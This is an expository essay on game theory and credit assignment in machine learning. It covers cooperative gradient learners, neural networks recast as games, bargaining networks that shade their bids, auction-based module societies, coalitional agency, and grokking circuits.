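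Peshkin and colleagues also tried separate learners in a simulated soccer game on a six-by-five grid. Two learning agents played against one opponent with a fixed strategy. Each agent could detect who had the ball and what was in the four neighbouring squares, but not its own position on the field. For comparison, a central program received both agents' observations and used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. Some of its runs ended in a good strategy and others in a bad one, and the separate learners did considerably better.

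The separate learners had also learned to cooperate. When Peshkin and colleagues removed the option to pass the ball, the pair did significantly worse against an opponent that chased the ball and against one that guarded its goal. The comparison with Q-learning is weak evidence about central control itself, since the two methods also used different kinds of policy. Peshkin and colleagues also could not tell how close the pair came to the best possible play, because solving the game exactly would have been impractical.

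### How a team gets stuck

A team whose members all want the same outcome can still fail to reach it if several of them must change together. Peshkin and colleagues show this with a small game adapted from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier.

Agent 1 moves first and chooses between a safe branch and a risky one. On the safe branch, both agents get +5 whatever they do next. On the risky branch, each agent picks a or b, and both get +10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. The agents always get the same payoff and can observe everything that has happened, so the game has no conflict of interest and no private information.

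Suppose agent 2 would pick a with probability q. If agent 1 takes the risky branch and picks a, the expected reward is 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10, which exceeds the safe branch's 5 only if q is above 0.75. If agent 1 picks b instead, q must be below 0.25. For any q from 0.25 to 0.75, agent 1 does best by staying on the safe branch. Agent 2 then gets 5 whatever q is, and has no reason to become more predictable. Neither agent can gain by changing alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium with half the reward they could have had.

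Learning by small steps can drift towards this equilibrium. Let p be the probability that agent 1 takes the risky branch and x the probability that agent 1 then picks a. The expected reward is

5(1 − p) + 10p(2x − 1)(2q − 1)

If x and q are both 0.6, the risky branch is worth only 0.4, so learning lowers p. The gradient pushing q up is 20p(2x − 1), so it shrinks as p falls, from 2 when p is 0.5 to 0.04 when p is 0.01. As agent 1 learns to avoid the risky branch, agent 2 gets less practice at the skill that would have made the branch worth taking.

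In Peshkin and colleagues' experiment, the agents typically moved towards the safe equilibrium early in a run but later left it. The formula that turned parameters into probabilities could never produce a probability of exactly zero, so agent 1 still took the risky branch now and then, and agent 2 slowly became predictable. The average reward over ten runs ended very close to 10. This is encouraging, but the game had only three important probabilities, and Peshkin and colleagues left open whether the gradient would stay strong enough in more complex games.

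Two further theorems in the paper compare Nash equilibria with the points where gradient learning stops. By Theorem 3, some local optima are not Nash equilibria. With agent 2's parameter fixed, the reward might have two peaks as agent 1's parameter varies. Gradient learning can settle on the lower peak, even though agent 1 could raise the reward by itself by jumping to the higher one.

According to Theorem 2, every strict Nash equilibrium, one where any change by a single agent lowers the reward, is a local optimum for gradient learning. The proof has a gap because it checks only changes by one agent at a time. Suppose the reward is −x² − y² + 3xy, where agent 1 controls x and agent 2 controls y. The point x = y = 0 is a strict equilibrium because either agent lowers the reward by moving alone. But if both move to 0.1, the reward rises from 0 to 0.01. The point is a saddle, a maximum in some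 directions and a minimum in others, so gradient learning that starts near it will usually move away. The theorem does hold for strict equilibria in one-shot games with a finite list of actions, where each agent plays a single action with certainty and any small shift towards other actions lowers the reward.

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by moving alone, however large the move, while at a local optimum no small move helps, even if several players move at once. Gradient descent changes all the weights together, so it can leave some equilibria where players moving one at a time would get stuck. Because its steps are small, it can also stop at a point where a single player could do better with a large move.

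The team version of buyer and seller has a trap of the kind that gradient descent can escape. Suppose A has one bit but has not yet learned to use it, and sends "high" with probability ½ + s(v − ½). B trades when c is below ½ + r after "high" and below ½ − r after "low". The expected gain works out as

1/8 + rs/6 − r²/2

If r and s are both 0, the message carries no information and B ignores it. Changing s alone does nothing, because B is not responding to the message. Changing r alone lowers the gain, because B would be responding to noise. But raising s to 0.6 and r to 0.1 together increases the gain by 0.005. If s starts at even a small positive value, gradient descent increases r, which then leads it to increase s as well. If s starts out negative, r also becomes negative, and the two components settle on the opposite code, in which "low" means a high value. That code works too, because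 both components use it.

Components that share weights can get stuck below the best possible payoff in a different way. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same group. If both taxis must follow the same rule, they do best by each tossing a fair coin, for an average of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this by changing its rule alone, because either choice averages 1.5 when the other taxi tosses a coin.

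Their main theorem generalizes the example to any game with a common payoff. A local optimum among symmetric strategies, where interchangeable players all follow the same rule, is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can raise the payoff by changing strategy alone, even by a large amount. But the two taxis can improve on the coin toss by changing together. If one leans slightly towards home and the other slightly towards work, the payoff rises, and it can keep rising to 2 as they lean further. Emmons and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of games, a local symmetric optimum is unstable in this way exactly when at least one player is randomizing.

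This matters because engineers often reuse the same weights in several parts of a network. Separate weights that start at slightly different random values can drift apart and specialize, as the taxis would if each had its own rule. Copies of one set of weights can't specialize unless they receive different inputs. A common rule isn't always much of a handicap, though. Emmons and colleagues also imagine ten robots that earn 1 if they all play a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays b while the other nine play a. If they must all follow the same rule, the chance that exactly one plays b is at best about 39 per cent, so they do better by all playing a.

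### Turning a network into a game

Peshkin and colleagues' agents are separate policies in a shared environment. The units of a neural network are more tightly connected, because each unit's output becomes part of the next unit's input. *Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) showed that training such a network can also be written as a game with three types of player.

- A protagonist sits at every unit beyond the inputs and chooses the weights on that unit's incoming connections. All the protagonists receive the same payoff.
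- A "zanni", a name that Schuurmans and Zinkevich take from the servants of traditional comedy, sits at every unit and chooses a straight line for each training example. The line must lie on or below the unit's activation function, the fixed curve that turns the unit's total input into its output. The zanni's payoff is the height of the line at the input that actually arrives.
- A single antagonist chooses a straight line on or below the loss function for each example, and gains what the protagonists lose.

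The lines make the players' choices easy to predict. Suppose a unit squares its input and the input is 1. The line 2z − 1 touches the curve z² at z = 1, and no other line that stays on or below the curve is as high there. The best choice is always the line that touches the curve at the unit's input, so it has the same value and slope there as the unit's function. Once every zanni and the antagonist have chosen their best lines, the protagonists' shared payoff equals the negative of the loss, and its gradient equals the negative of the gradient that backpropagation computes.

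The two-weight chain from the planner's example illustrates the game. It starts with an output y of 1 and a loss of 0.5, and the antagonist's best line there is 1.5 − y. The protagonists then receive y − 1.5, so either could gain by raising its weight, and the game is not in equilibrium. When both weights are √2, the loss is zero and the antagonist's line is flat, so neither protagonist can gain and the game is in equilibrium.

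The game is also in equilibrium when both weights are 0. The output is then 0, the loss is 2, and changing only one weight has no effect because the other still multiplies everything by zero. If the two protagonists moved their weights to 1 together, the loss would fall to 0.5. Schuurmans and Zinkevich note in a footnote that several players acting jointly can sometimes improve on an equilibrium.

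Gradient descent would stay at zero if it started exactly there, but from weights of 0.01 each, with steps of 0.1, both weights pass 1 after 27 steps. It can still get stuck if the weights start at exactly 0.1 and −0.1. The output then has the wrong sign and each weight's update shrinks the other's contribution, so every step moves both towards zero. Any slight difference in size between the weights would eventually get gradient descent unstuck.

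Schuurmans and Zinkevich's main theorem covers the general case. If the weights are unrestricted, the equilibria of the game correspond exactly to the critical points of training, where the gradient is zero. If the weights are bounded, the equilibria also include points on the boundary where gradient descent would push the weights directly outwards.

The theorem guarantees less stability than the word "equilibrium" might suggest. When one protagonist considers a different weight, all the lines stay fixed, so the payoff is linear in that weight however far it moves, whereas the real loss may curve. A unit could therefore be at equilibrium in the game even though a large change to its own weights would lower the real loss. This possibility is consistent with Peshkin and colleagues' Theorem 3, which uses the real reward to test whether a player can gain.

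The self-interested zannis don't reintroduce bargaining. Each has a single best line once the weights are known, and the activation functions they imitate are part of the network's design. They have nothing to withhold from the protagonists, who set the weights and all have the same interests.

The result covers networks whose activation functions are smooth and convex, meaning they have no sharp corners and never curve downwards. This excludes the popular rectifier, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and therefore has a sharp corner at zero. Schuurmans and Zinkevich note that a smooth function can approximate a rectifier as closely as desired, and they used one in their experiments. They can also handle the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions by writing each as the difference of two convex functions. When several connections must have the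 same weight, one player has to control them all.

"Deep Learning Games" reports a test of whether separate players could train a network by methods from game theory. In regret matching, each player keeps a tally of how much better each option would have done in the past, and favours the options with the largest positive tallies. On a standard set of handwritten digits, regret matching learned about as fast as a well-tuned version of RMSprop, a variant of gradient descent, and made fewer errors on new images than the standard methods did. It also set many weights to zero, including 63 per cent of those in the last layer of one network. The networks were small by present standards, but the experiment shows that treating a network as separate players can lead to a working training method.

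Balduzzi (2016), in *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games*, starts from the rectifier instead. He treats each unit as a player whose loss is the loss of the whole network. Backpropagation supplies the gradients, and each unit adjusts its own weights. In a gated game, a unit whose rectifier outputs zero has no loss and makes no update in that round. While a unit is active, the loss is convex in its own weights, so the unit's own problem has no local minima that are not global, even though the network as a whole may have many.

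In networks without curved activation functions, according to Balduzzi, each unit in effect fits whatever the other units leave unexplained. In the chain, if both weights are 1, the best value for either weight with the other held fixed is 2. If both jump to 2 at the same time, the output becomes 4. The best value for each is then 1, so both jump back, and the output alternates between 1 and 4 without ever reaching 2. The small steps of gradient descent avoid this cycle because neither weight moves far before the gradient takes account of the other's change. Members of a team can therefore overshoot even when they share the same aim, if each corrects the whole error.

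Balduzzi proves that if each unit's regret falls towards zero, the record of the network's weights during training converges to a correlated equilibrium. A unit's regret is how much worse it did than it would have done with the best fixed weights in hindsight, counting only the rounds when it was active. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint choices from which no player would gain by switching alone, a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes the weights stay within fixed bounds.

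Schuurmans and Zinkevich object that the gated game is not a game in the standard form, because its gates depend on the players' choices in some of Balduzzi's arguments but not in others. They also point out that he shows that local minima of the loss are equilibria but does not account for all the equilibria. Some of the convergence results he cites apply to two-player games with finitely many actions, and it was an open question whether they extend to games with many units and continuous weights.

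Neither game is evidence that units have preferences. Balduzzi remarks that any neural network can be turned into a game by treating its units as players, and the theorist who does so chooses the payoffs. The exercise is useful because it shows what follows if the payoffs are identical. The players then have no reason to deceive one another, but they can still do badly if they lack information or settle on a poor joint arrangement.

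How often networks settle on a poor arrangement is an empirical question. Balduzzi cites work by Anna Choromanska and colleagues suggesting that most local optima in neural networks have error rates fairly close to the best possible, in which case coordination failures would be common but add little error. An engineer who suspects a more serious failure can train again from different random weights, or widen the network so that its components can exchange more information. Neither remedy would help a self-interested buyer and seller, who would have the same reasons to misstate their valuations in every new negotiation.

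## The case that separately credited modules bargain like self-interested agents

A network is comparable to a team only if all its components are trained on one shared objective. If engineers instead give each module its own objective, training improves each module's score on that objective but does not optimize the modules' combined score.

### The effect that drops out

Suppose that two modules each choose a number, x₁ and x₂, for the amount of work they do, and that module i receives

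u_i = (x₁ + x₂) − x_i²

Every unit of work adds to both modules' payoffs, but the penalty for that work is subtracted only from the payoff of the module that does it. The slope of module 1's payoff with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2x₁, so separate credit moves x₁ to 1/2, and likewise x₂. Each module gets 0.75, for a total of 1.5.

Under shared credit, training adjusts both modules to raise the total, 2(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₂². The slope with respect to x₁ becomes 2 − 2x₁, which reaches zero at x₁ = 1. Each module gets 1, for a total of 2. The slope is 1 higher than under separate credit, which leaves out the value to module 2 of a unit of module 1's work. Economists call this kind of effect on another party an externality.

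Even if training starts at the better outcome, with both numbers at 1, the separate slopes are −1, so training moves both back down. If module 1 alone went back to 1/2, its payoff would rise from 1 to 1.25, while module 2's would fall to 0.5. The shortfall from separate credit also grows with the number of modules. Ten modules with payoffs of the same form would each settle at 1/2 under separate credit, for a total payoff of 47.5. Shared credit would take each to 5, for a total of 250.

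The modules in this example have full information and can communicate freely, so the loss comes entirely from how credit is assigned. A contract setting both numbers to 1 could repair it, since each module does better there than with both at 1/2. A price could repair it too. If module 2 paid module 1 an amount p per unit of work, module 1 would choose x₁ = (1 + p)/2, so a price of 1 would bring x₁ to 1. But training module 2 on its own payoff wouldn't lead it to offer that price. After paying, module 2 keeps (1 − p)(1 + p)/2 = (1 − p²)/2 from module 1's work, which is largest when p is zero, because module 1 supplies half a unit without payment. Separate credit therefore creates gains to bargain over and an incentive for each module to hold out. If only module 2 had information about how much the work was worth to it, it would also have an incentive to understate the amount.

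### Networks that learn to shade their bids

In *Learning equilibrium in bilateral bargaining games*, Bichler, Kohring and colleagues (2022) trained one neural network as the buyer and another as the seller. The first received the buyer's value and produced a bid, and the second received the seller's cost and produced an asking price. Values, costs and the midpoint rule were the same as in the earlier example. Each network climbed the gradient of its own average payoff against the other's current strategy, and both updated at the same time.

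Averaging ordinary derivatives over many meetings would have pushed the networks' bids down without limit. In any single meeting that ends in a trade, a slightly lower bid lowers the price and raises the buyer's payoff, but the derivative doesn't reflect the sudden drop to zero when a bid becomes too low to trade. Bichler and colleagues used a method that accounts for these drops. It adds random noise to a network's weights many times, measures the average payoff of each altered version over a large batch of simulated meetings, and moves the weights towards the versions with higher payoffs.

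Bichler and colleagues first taught both networks to bid honestly, then trained them on separate payoffs for 2,000 rounds, repeating the experiment with ten random seeds. The networks reliably learned the equilibrium with linear strategies, in which both sides shade their bids. The learned bids typically differed from that equilibrium by about 0.008. Against an equilibrium seller, the buyer's learned strategy earned 0.28 per cent less than the equilibrium strategy would have, and the seller's shortfall was 0.04 per cent.

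The pair ended with about 84 per cent of the possible gain from trade, in line with the theoretical 27/32. The networks had started with all of it, because they bid honestly and two honest traders make every worthwhile trade. Training made each network a better bargainer but reduced their joint gain by nearly a sixth. Shared credit would not have changed their honest bids, because the price cancels out of the sum of the two payoffs. Honest bidding therefore already maximizes the sum, and its gradient there is zero.

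The payment rule mattered as much as the learning. Bichler and colleagues also tried the mediator's subsidized scheme, under which honest bidding is the best strategy. Except for starts that produced no trade, networks with random initial weights learned bids within about 0.009 of honest ones, and trade was efficient.

A different algorithm, which divides values and bids into a grid and learns a probability for each combination, found worse bargains. When Bichler and colleagues started it near the linear equilibrium, it stayed there, but from random starts it settled on strategies that use only a few distinct bids. An extreme case shows why such strategies can last. Suppose the seller asks for 1/2 if her cost is below that and otherwise asks for 1, while the buyer bids 1/2 if his value is above that and otherwise bids 0. Neither can gain by changing alone. They trade in a quarter of meetings,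 with an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain is 1/8. A team that could send no messages would do equally well. The same strategies are also an equilibrium at any other price between 0 and 1, and at a price of 0.9 the expected gain falls to 0.045, about a quarter of the first best. Self-interested learners can therefore lose value by settling on a poor convention as well as by shading their bids.

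Risk aversion raised the traders' efficiency under the midpoint rule from about 84 per cent to more than 99 per cent at the strongest setting, because traders who want to avoid missing a deal make offers closer to their true values.

The theory behind these results is weaker than the experiments. Bichler and colleagues prove convergence only for learning that starts close enough to the equilibrium and uses straight-line strategies, exact gradients and small steps. They also show that a condition that would guarantee convergence from any starting point does not hold in this game. Still, the experiments show that using gradient descent is not enough to remove bargaining problems. All the weights within each network shared one payoff, and bargaining took place only between networks with different payoffs.

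### Modules that bid for the right to act

Researchers have built systems of separately credited modules since the 1980s, hoping that a market among simple modules would assign credit. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik et al., 2020) traces this approach to John Holland's bucket brigade. Holland's system had many small rules, each able to act only under certain conditions. At each step, the eligible rules bid for the right to act, and the winner paid its bid to the previous step's winner.

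Payments between modules move credit backwards along a chain. Suppose that modules A, B and C must act in turn, and that only C's action brings a reward, which is 0.8.

| Module | Bid it pays | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 (to the system) | 0.5 from B | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 (to A) | 0.6 from C | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 (to B) | 0.8 reward | 0.2 |

A earns a profit without receiving the reward itself, because its action put the system in a state that B would pay for. If another module had C's skill, it could bid 0.7 and still make a profit. Such competition pushes the bids towards 0.8 at every step, and the value of the final reward spreads back along the chain.

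Without competition, the chain breaks down for the same reason that the buyer shades his bid. A module that pays what it bids does best with the lowest bid that still wins. If C has no rival, it can win with a bid near zero, so B earns almost nothing and has no reason to pay A.

Jürgen Schmidhuber later required that credits be conserved, and also built a version in which the payments were changes to a neural network's weights. Eric Baum's Hayek machine enforced property rights more strictly, so the winner of each auction in effect owned the world until selling it to the next winner. The machine removed modules that went broke and introduced new ones. Baum also observed that a module's bid ought to equal its Q-value, the total reward expected if it acts now and the system acts as well as possible afterwards. Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that modules pursuing their own profit under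 any of these schemes would produce the best behaviour for the whole system.

### Second prices and clones

To get such a proof, Chang and colleagues switched to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose that acting is worth 0.6 to a module. If the best rival bid is 0.5, any bid above 0.5 wins at a price of 0.5, and any bid below it forgoes a profit of 0.1. If the best rival bid is 0.7, winning would mean a loss of at least 0.1. A bid of 0.6 gives the right result in both cases, so bidding its true value is the module's best strategy whatever the others bid.

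That argument assumes the module knows what acting is worth. In a chain, the worth of acting depends on what the next module will pay. Chang and colleagues therefore define the winner's profit at step t as

profit = reward + γ × (highest bid at step t + 1) − (second-highest bid at step t)

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. Honest bidding then becomes a weaker kind of equilibrium. If every other module bids its Q-value, a module can do no better than to bid its own, and the system as a whole behaves optimally. But if the others bid badly, honesty may no longer be best.

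Worse equilibria exist too. Suppose module 1's action is worth 1 and module 2's is worth 2, but module 1 bids 100 and module 2 bids 0. Module 1 wins, pays nothing and collects 1. Module 2 could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100 for an action worth 2. Neither gains by changing its bid, so the system keeps choosing the worse action.

Chang and colleagues address this by creating at least two copies of every module, a design they call a cloned Vickrey society. A module and its clone have the same skill and therefore the same value for acting, so at the honest equilibrium the two highest bids are equal and the winner pays what it bid. Cloning also supplies the competition that the bucket brigade lacked, and a module that bids far above its value now risks paying more than that value.

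They first tested the design on a choice among four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In each round they removed some modules at random, so that every module sometimes won and learned its value. Of the auction designs they compared, the cloned society bid closest to the true values and made the best choices. Without clones, the Vickrey bids were more spread out, because winners faced no penalty for overbidding.

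The next experiment used a row of six states, with a reward of 0.8 for reaching the far end within 20 steps. When modules had no clones and had to pay what they bid, they learned to bid almost nothing, as the argument about C predicts. The version that learned the task in the fewest trials had clones, charged each winner the second-highest bid, and passed exactly that amount to the previous winner.

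The society could also choose among larger skills. Using pretrained subroutines, it learned to open a door and walk to a green goal. When Chang and colleagues moved the reward to a blue goal, it adapted faster than a single controller choosing among the same subroutines, with fewer and smaller weight changes. Another version chose two operations in sequence from a set of six to straighten distorted images of digits, and a fixed classifier then recognized about 93 per cent of the images.

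### Credits that need not balance

Credits inside a program are only numbers, so the program can create any number of them. The balanced-budget condition of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem therefore does not constrain modules that trade in credits. If the credits serve only to direct training, the program can cover the honest scheme's average subsidy of 1/6 by adding it to a running total, without making anyone poorer. Bichler and colleagues' networks traded efficiently under such a subsidy.

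Without clones, though, a Vickrey auction can create credits, because the previous winner receives the highest bid while the new winner pays only the second-highest. Suppose the two leading bids for a state are both 0.5 and one module raises its bid to 5. It still pays 0.5, but the previous winner now receives 5 and learns that reaching this state is worth 5. The system may then keep returning to a state that leads nowhere, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble. In their experiment with a row of six states, the version that paid out more than it collected learned bids close to the correct values, but the module that moved left outbid the one that moved right, even when each had a clone.

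Unbalanced credits are therefore harmless in a single trade but risky when one module's price serves as another's training signal. An engineer who subsidizes honesty has to keep the subsidy from inflating another module's training signal above the value of that module's work.

Copying the buyer is another way around the theorem, which assumes that only the buyer knows the buyer's value. Suppose two copies know the same value v and compete in a Vickrey auction in which the seller's reported cost is the lowest acceptable price. Both copies bid v, so the winner pays v to the seller. The seller has no reason to lie, since her report affects only whether the sale happens. Every worthwhile trade takes place, the payments balance, and the seller collects the whole expected gain of 1/6. Engineers can easily copy a module, but nobody can copy a human buyer along with his private knowledge.

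This works only if the copies compete. If training rewarded the two copies for their joint profit, v minus the lower of their bids, the lower bid would fall towards zero or the seller's minimum price, as in a bidding ring. Shared credit fixes the externality in the two-module example, but here it would help two modules against a third. Whether it solves the problem depends on whether the group that shares credit includes everyone affected.

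### A reason to want separate credit

Engineers might put up with these problems if separate credit made a system easier to change. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a taqueria where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third wraps the burrito. If bad meat makes customers ill, their complaints should change only what the second cook does.

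A learning rule passes the paper's test for this if, given the record of what happened and the modules as they were before the corrections, the correction sent to one module provides no information about the correction sent to another. Chang and colleagues measure this information by how much knowing one correction shortens the shortest program that produces the other. No general method can compute that quantity, so they use a substitute they call the modularity criterion. They draw the learning algorithm as a diagram of which quantities feed into which, and the rule fails if some hidden quantity feeds into two corrections.

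| Learning rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | Fails | The probabilities of all actions must sum to 1, so every correction depends on every bid |
| Temporal-difference learning over several steps | Fails | The same sum of later rewards feeds the corrections for several steps |
| Single-step temporal-difference learning | Passes if no two steps lead to the same state | Each correction depends only on its own step and the bids at the next one |

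Temporal-difference learning adjusts an estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for what comes next. A policy gradient also changes the scores of actions that were not chosen. Suppose a policy picks among three actions with probability 1/3 each, takes action A and gets a reward of 1. The policy gradient raises A's score by an amount proportional to 2/3 and lowers each of the other two scores by an amount proportional to 1/3. Single-step temporal-difference learning changes only A's estimate. If that estimate is 0.5, the immediate reward is 0 and the best estimate at the next state is 0.8, A's estimate moves up towards 0.8.

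Besides passing the criterion, modules need separate weights, because modules that share weights can't change independently, whatever corrections they receive. Of the methods the paper considers, only the cloned Vickrey society meets both requirements when neural networks compute the bids. Chang and colleagues add that engineers could easily make existing single-step methods qualify by giving each action its own network.

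The experiments used very small tasks. In one, the best sequence of actions was A, B, C, and after training the researchers changed the task so that only the last action needed to be different. The cloned Vickrey society had learned the original task about as fast as PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, but it adapted to the change 13.9 times as efficiently. This was the largest gap, and the society also adapted faster in the other eight transfer problems, each run with ten random seeds.

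Giving PPO a separate network for each action helped, but it still adapted more slowly than the society. The bids show that when the last action began to fail, the corrections also disturbed the first two decisions, which had been right, and PPO had to learn them again. In another experiment, after learning one task and then a second, the society relearned the first more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well as the society. The separate weights seem to have mattered more there than the separate credit. Chang and colleagues limit their conclusions to these experiments, and note that their theory concerns programs of growing length, so it makes no exact prediction about any particular program.

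A learning algorithm can pass the criterion without its modules bargaining. Ordinary Q-learning with a table of numbers passes, and the table entries can't misreport strategically. But the criterion does establish that local corrections can be useful, which gives an engineer who wants a system that adapts quickly to small changes a reason to divide credit rather than share it. The engineer then has to watch for the externalities and shaded bids that may follow.

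### Newer markets

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) extends the bucket brigade to a market with many goods. The paper classes the older systems as "deep" markets, because a single item, the whole state of the world, passes down a line of owners. In its "wide" market, the state consists of many separate goods, and a module buys only the ones it uses. A module that can predict the prices of its outputs can use the chain rule to work out what to offer for its inputs, which is the calculation backpropagation performs.

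They also prove that for every fully connected network with rectifiers, some deep market does exactly the same computation from input to output. The proof treats each layer's computation as one a module could perform, and gives wealth only to the modules whose weights match the network's. We can infer little from this about how real networks behave, because the result holds for any such network however it was trained, and the theorist assigns the wealth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say the market's own training is different. Modules gain or lose wealth, and no gradient adjusts them.

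Several old bargaining problems return in the wide market. Finding prices that balance supply and demand for many goods at once is often computationally intractable, so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that some method for doing it exists. An owner might also refuse to sell, so they suggest charging a small rent, a fixed fraction of the owner's wealth at every step, so that holding out costs money.

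In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market of agents that all run on the same frozen language model and differ only in their written instructions, which determine when each agent may act and what it does. The highest eligible bidder acts, pays the previous winner and keeps any reward. Agents also pay rent, and the system deletes those whose wealth falls below zero. It copies the instructions of wealthy agents with small changes and rewrites the instructions of bankrupt ones.

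A population of weak agents, whose answers averaged 128 tokens (words or parts of words), improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent correct on a set of mathematics problems in the best run. The average run reached 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent reported for the same model answering without restrictions. Changing the size of the rent or the rewards lowered the average to between 39.0 and 41.8 per cent. On questions about company accounts, where each agent could use only one of four tools, the market rose from 45 to 60 per cent, while a single agent with all the tools scored 45 per cent. The market also beat a single agent by about 9 per cent on a chip-design task.

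Qi and colleagues' agents can't lower their bids strategically, because the system sets each bid only once. The first time a new agent could act, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one turn. If the turn earns less than the agent paid, repeated wins will bankrupt it, and if it earns more, the agent stays. Bids can therefore rise towards what acting is worth without any agent trying to keep the price down. After training, the system keeps the bids but stops all payments, so the market becomes a fixed rule for deciding which agent acts. *Economy of Minds* is good evidence that a market can choose useful modules, but it doesn't test what happens when modules learn to bargain.

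### Coalitions whose members can lie

Chang and colleagues designed their market to solve a task. The theory of coalitional agency starts from the broader claim that any capable mind consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, each of which may consist of smaller subagents. On this view, theorists should ask what arrangement the subagents would accept.

The usual answer is that a group of rational agents should merge into a single agent whose utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each values every extra slice as much as the last. The merged agent would give all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. With equal weights, it would be indifferent to how they divide the cake, so a trivial bribe could persuade it to give every slice to one of them. Advocates of coalitional agency think that no such merger would last, because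 the loser would want to break it. They add that the weights depend on what Alice and Bob say they want, and either could lie.

As an alternative, advocates propose an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each member does best by playing its part honestly. For example, when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, neither has to trust the other. For a whole mind, advocates suggest prediction markets to settle what to believe, auctions to choose actions, and votes to settle what to value. They hope that rational subagents would arrive at something similar by bargaining over how to make decisions, but they have not proved it.

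Critics reply that an ideal merger should never choose an arrangement when another would be better for both Alice and Bob. The arrangements that cannot be improved for both at once are, roughly, those that maximize some weighted sum of their utilities, with an occasional coin toss. The merger also looks better in the cake example if the work needed per slice varies. Suppose that a day's work makes either three slices for Alice or one for Bob, or the reverse, with equal chances. Splitting the work evenly gives each an average of one slice. Doing all the work for whoever would get more slices that day gives each an average of 1.5, so both should agree to this before they know who that will be.

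Advocates reply that this better deal requires honesty and commitment. If Alice alone knows how cheaply she can be fed, she will claim that it is always cheap, and on days when Bob gets nothing he will want to leave. The two sides disagree here about whether the conditions of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem hold. The critics assume that the members can commit and that their preferences are known, while the advocates assume that neither is guaranteed.

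Software agents might narrow the gap by revealing their code, or by jointly building a successor whose code both can inspect. Inspection works best for an agent with a written utility function, because a neural network's goals, if it has any, are stored in millions of weights that nobody can easily read. An agent might also change its own goals before the inspection to strengthen its position, for example by making itself genuinely furious whenever it gets less than half the cake.

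Most of this argument doesn't apply to components trained on one loss, because it assumes agents that are already formed. The optimizer can change components without their consent or any knowledge of what they want. Illegible goals would keep two finished agents from merging, but they don't prevent a gradient step. The critics' ideal merger doesn't describe training either, because it is efficient by the members' preferences, not by the loss.

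Biology gives a reason to doubt that one theory fits every scale. An animal's organs mostly survive or die together, so evolution favours organs that cooperate, while separate animals can prosper at one another's expense. Components that share a loss resemble organs, and modules with separate payoffs are more like separate animals. Coalitional agency could still describe a network trained on one loss if training produced subagents with goals that differed from the loss. Those subagents would have interests to negotiate over, and the optimizer would no longer override them once training stopped.

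## Whether parts of a network trained on one loss have interests of their own

Modules trained on separate payoffs have separate interests by design. When every component receives the same loss, any separate interests would have to arise during training. The bargaining view requires that such interests arise, while the team view assumes they don't.

### A test for an interest

A component has an interest in an outcome if it steers towards that outcome when conditions change, and keeps doing so even when another outcome would give a lower loss. In the trading team, for example, component A signals the buyer's value v to component B, which has the seller's cost c and decides whether to trade. Suppose an engineer freezes the weights after training and then halves every number A sends to B. If A steers towards trade, it will send larger numbers to compensate. The engineer then sets v to 0.6 and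 c to 0.9, so a trade would lose 0.3. If A still steers towards trade, it has an interest in trading that conflicts with the loss.

If A instead makes up for the damaged connection only when doing so lowers the network's loss, it is steering towards a low loss, as a member of a team would. If A sends the same number whatever the engineer does to the connection, it isn't steering at all.

A component can correct for a change only if it receives information about that change. In a network that handles each input in a single pass, an early component receives no information about what later components did with its output. A language model generates one token at a time and takes its earlier tokens as input, so its components can respond to the results of earlier steps. Steering is therefore easier to imagine in a system that acts over many steps than in a single-pass network.

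A part of a network can grow or shrink during training without having interests. The optimizer raised both weights in the two-weight chain, but each weight just multiplies its input and has no aims. Researchers often write that circuits or features "compete" during training, and they are usually measuring this kind of growth.

### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

Power and colleagues reported in 2021 that small networks sometimes learn in two stages. The network first gets every training example right but does badly on new ones. Much later in training, it becomes accurate on new examples too, which they called grokking.

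*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking as a contest between two kinds of circuit, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into answers. Gradient descent quickly finds a memorizing circuit, which stores the training examples, and slowly finds a generalizing circuit, which computes the answer by a rule. The contest depends on weight decay, an extra term in the loss that grows with the square of the weights' size, or norm. A circuit is efficient if it can give the right answer a high score with a small norm.

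In a simplified version of their model, the right answer needs a score of 10, to which the generalizing circuit contributes g and the memorizing circuit contributes m. In a network with two layers of weights, a circuit's squared norm grows in proportion to its score. If memorizing takes four times as much squared norm per unit of score, the weight decay penalty is ½(g + 4m). Early in training, g is 0, m is 10 and the penalty is 20. Each unit of score that moves to the generalizing circuit lowers the penalty by 1.5, so gradient descent can keep lowering the loss after every training answer is right, until g is 10 and the penalty is 5.

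With only one layer of weights, the weight penalty is ½(g² + 4m²). It is lowest when g is 8 and m is 2, where it equals 40, compared with 50 for the generalizing circuit alone. At that point, the penalty rises at the same rate, 8 per unit of score, whichever circuit supplies the increase, as it would if a planner had divided the work between two plants.

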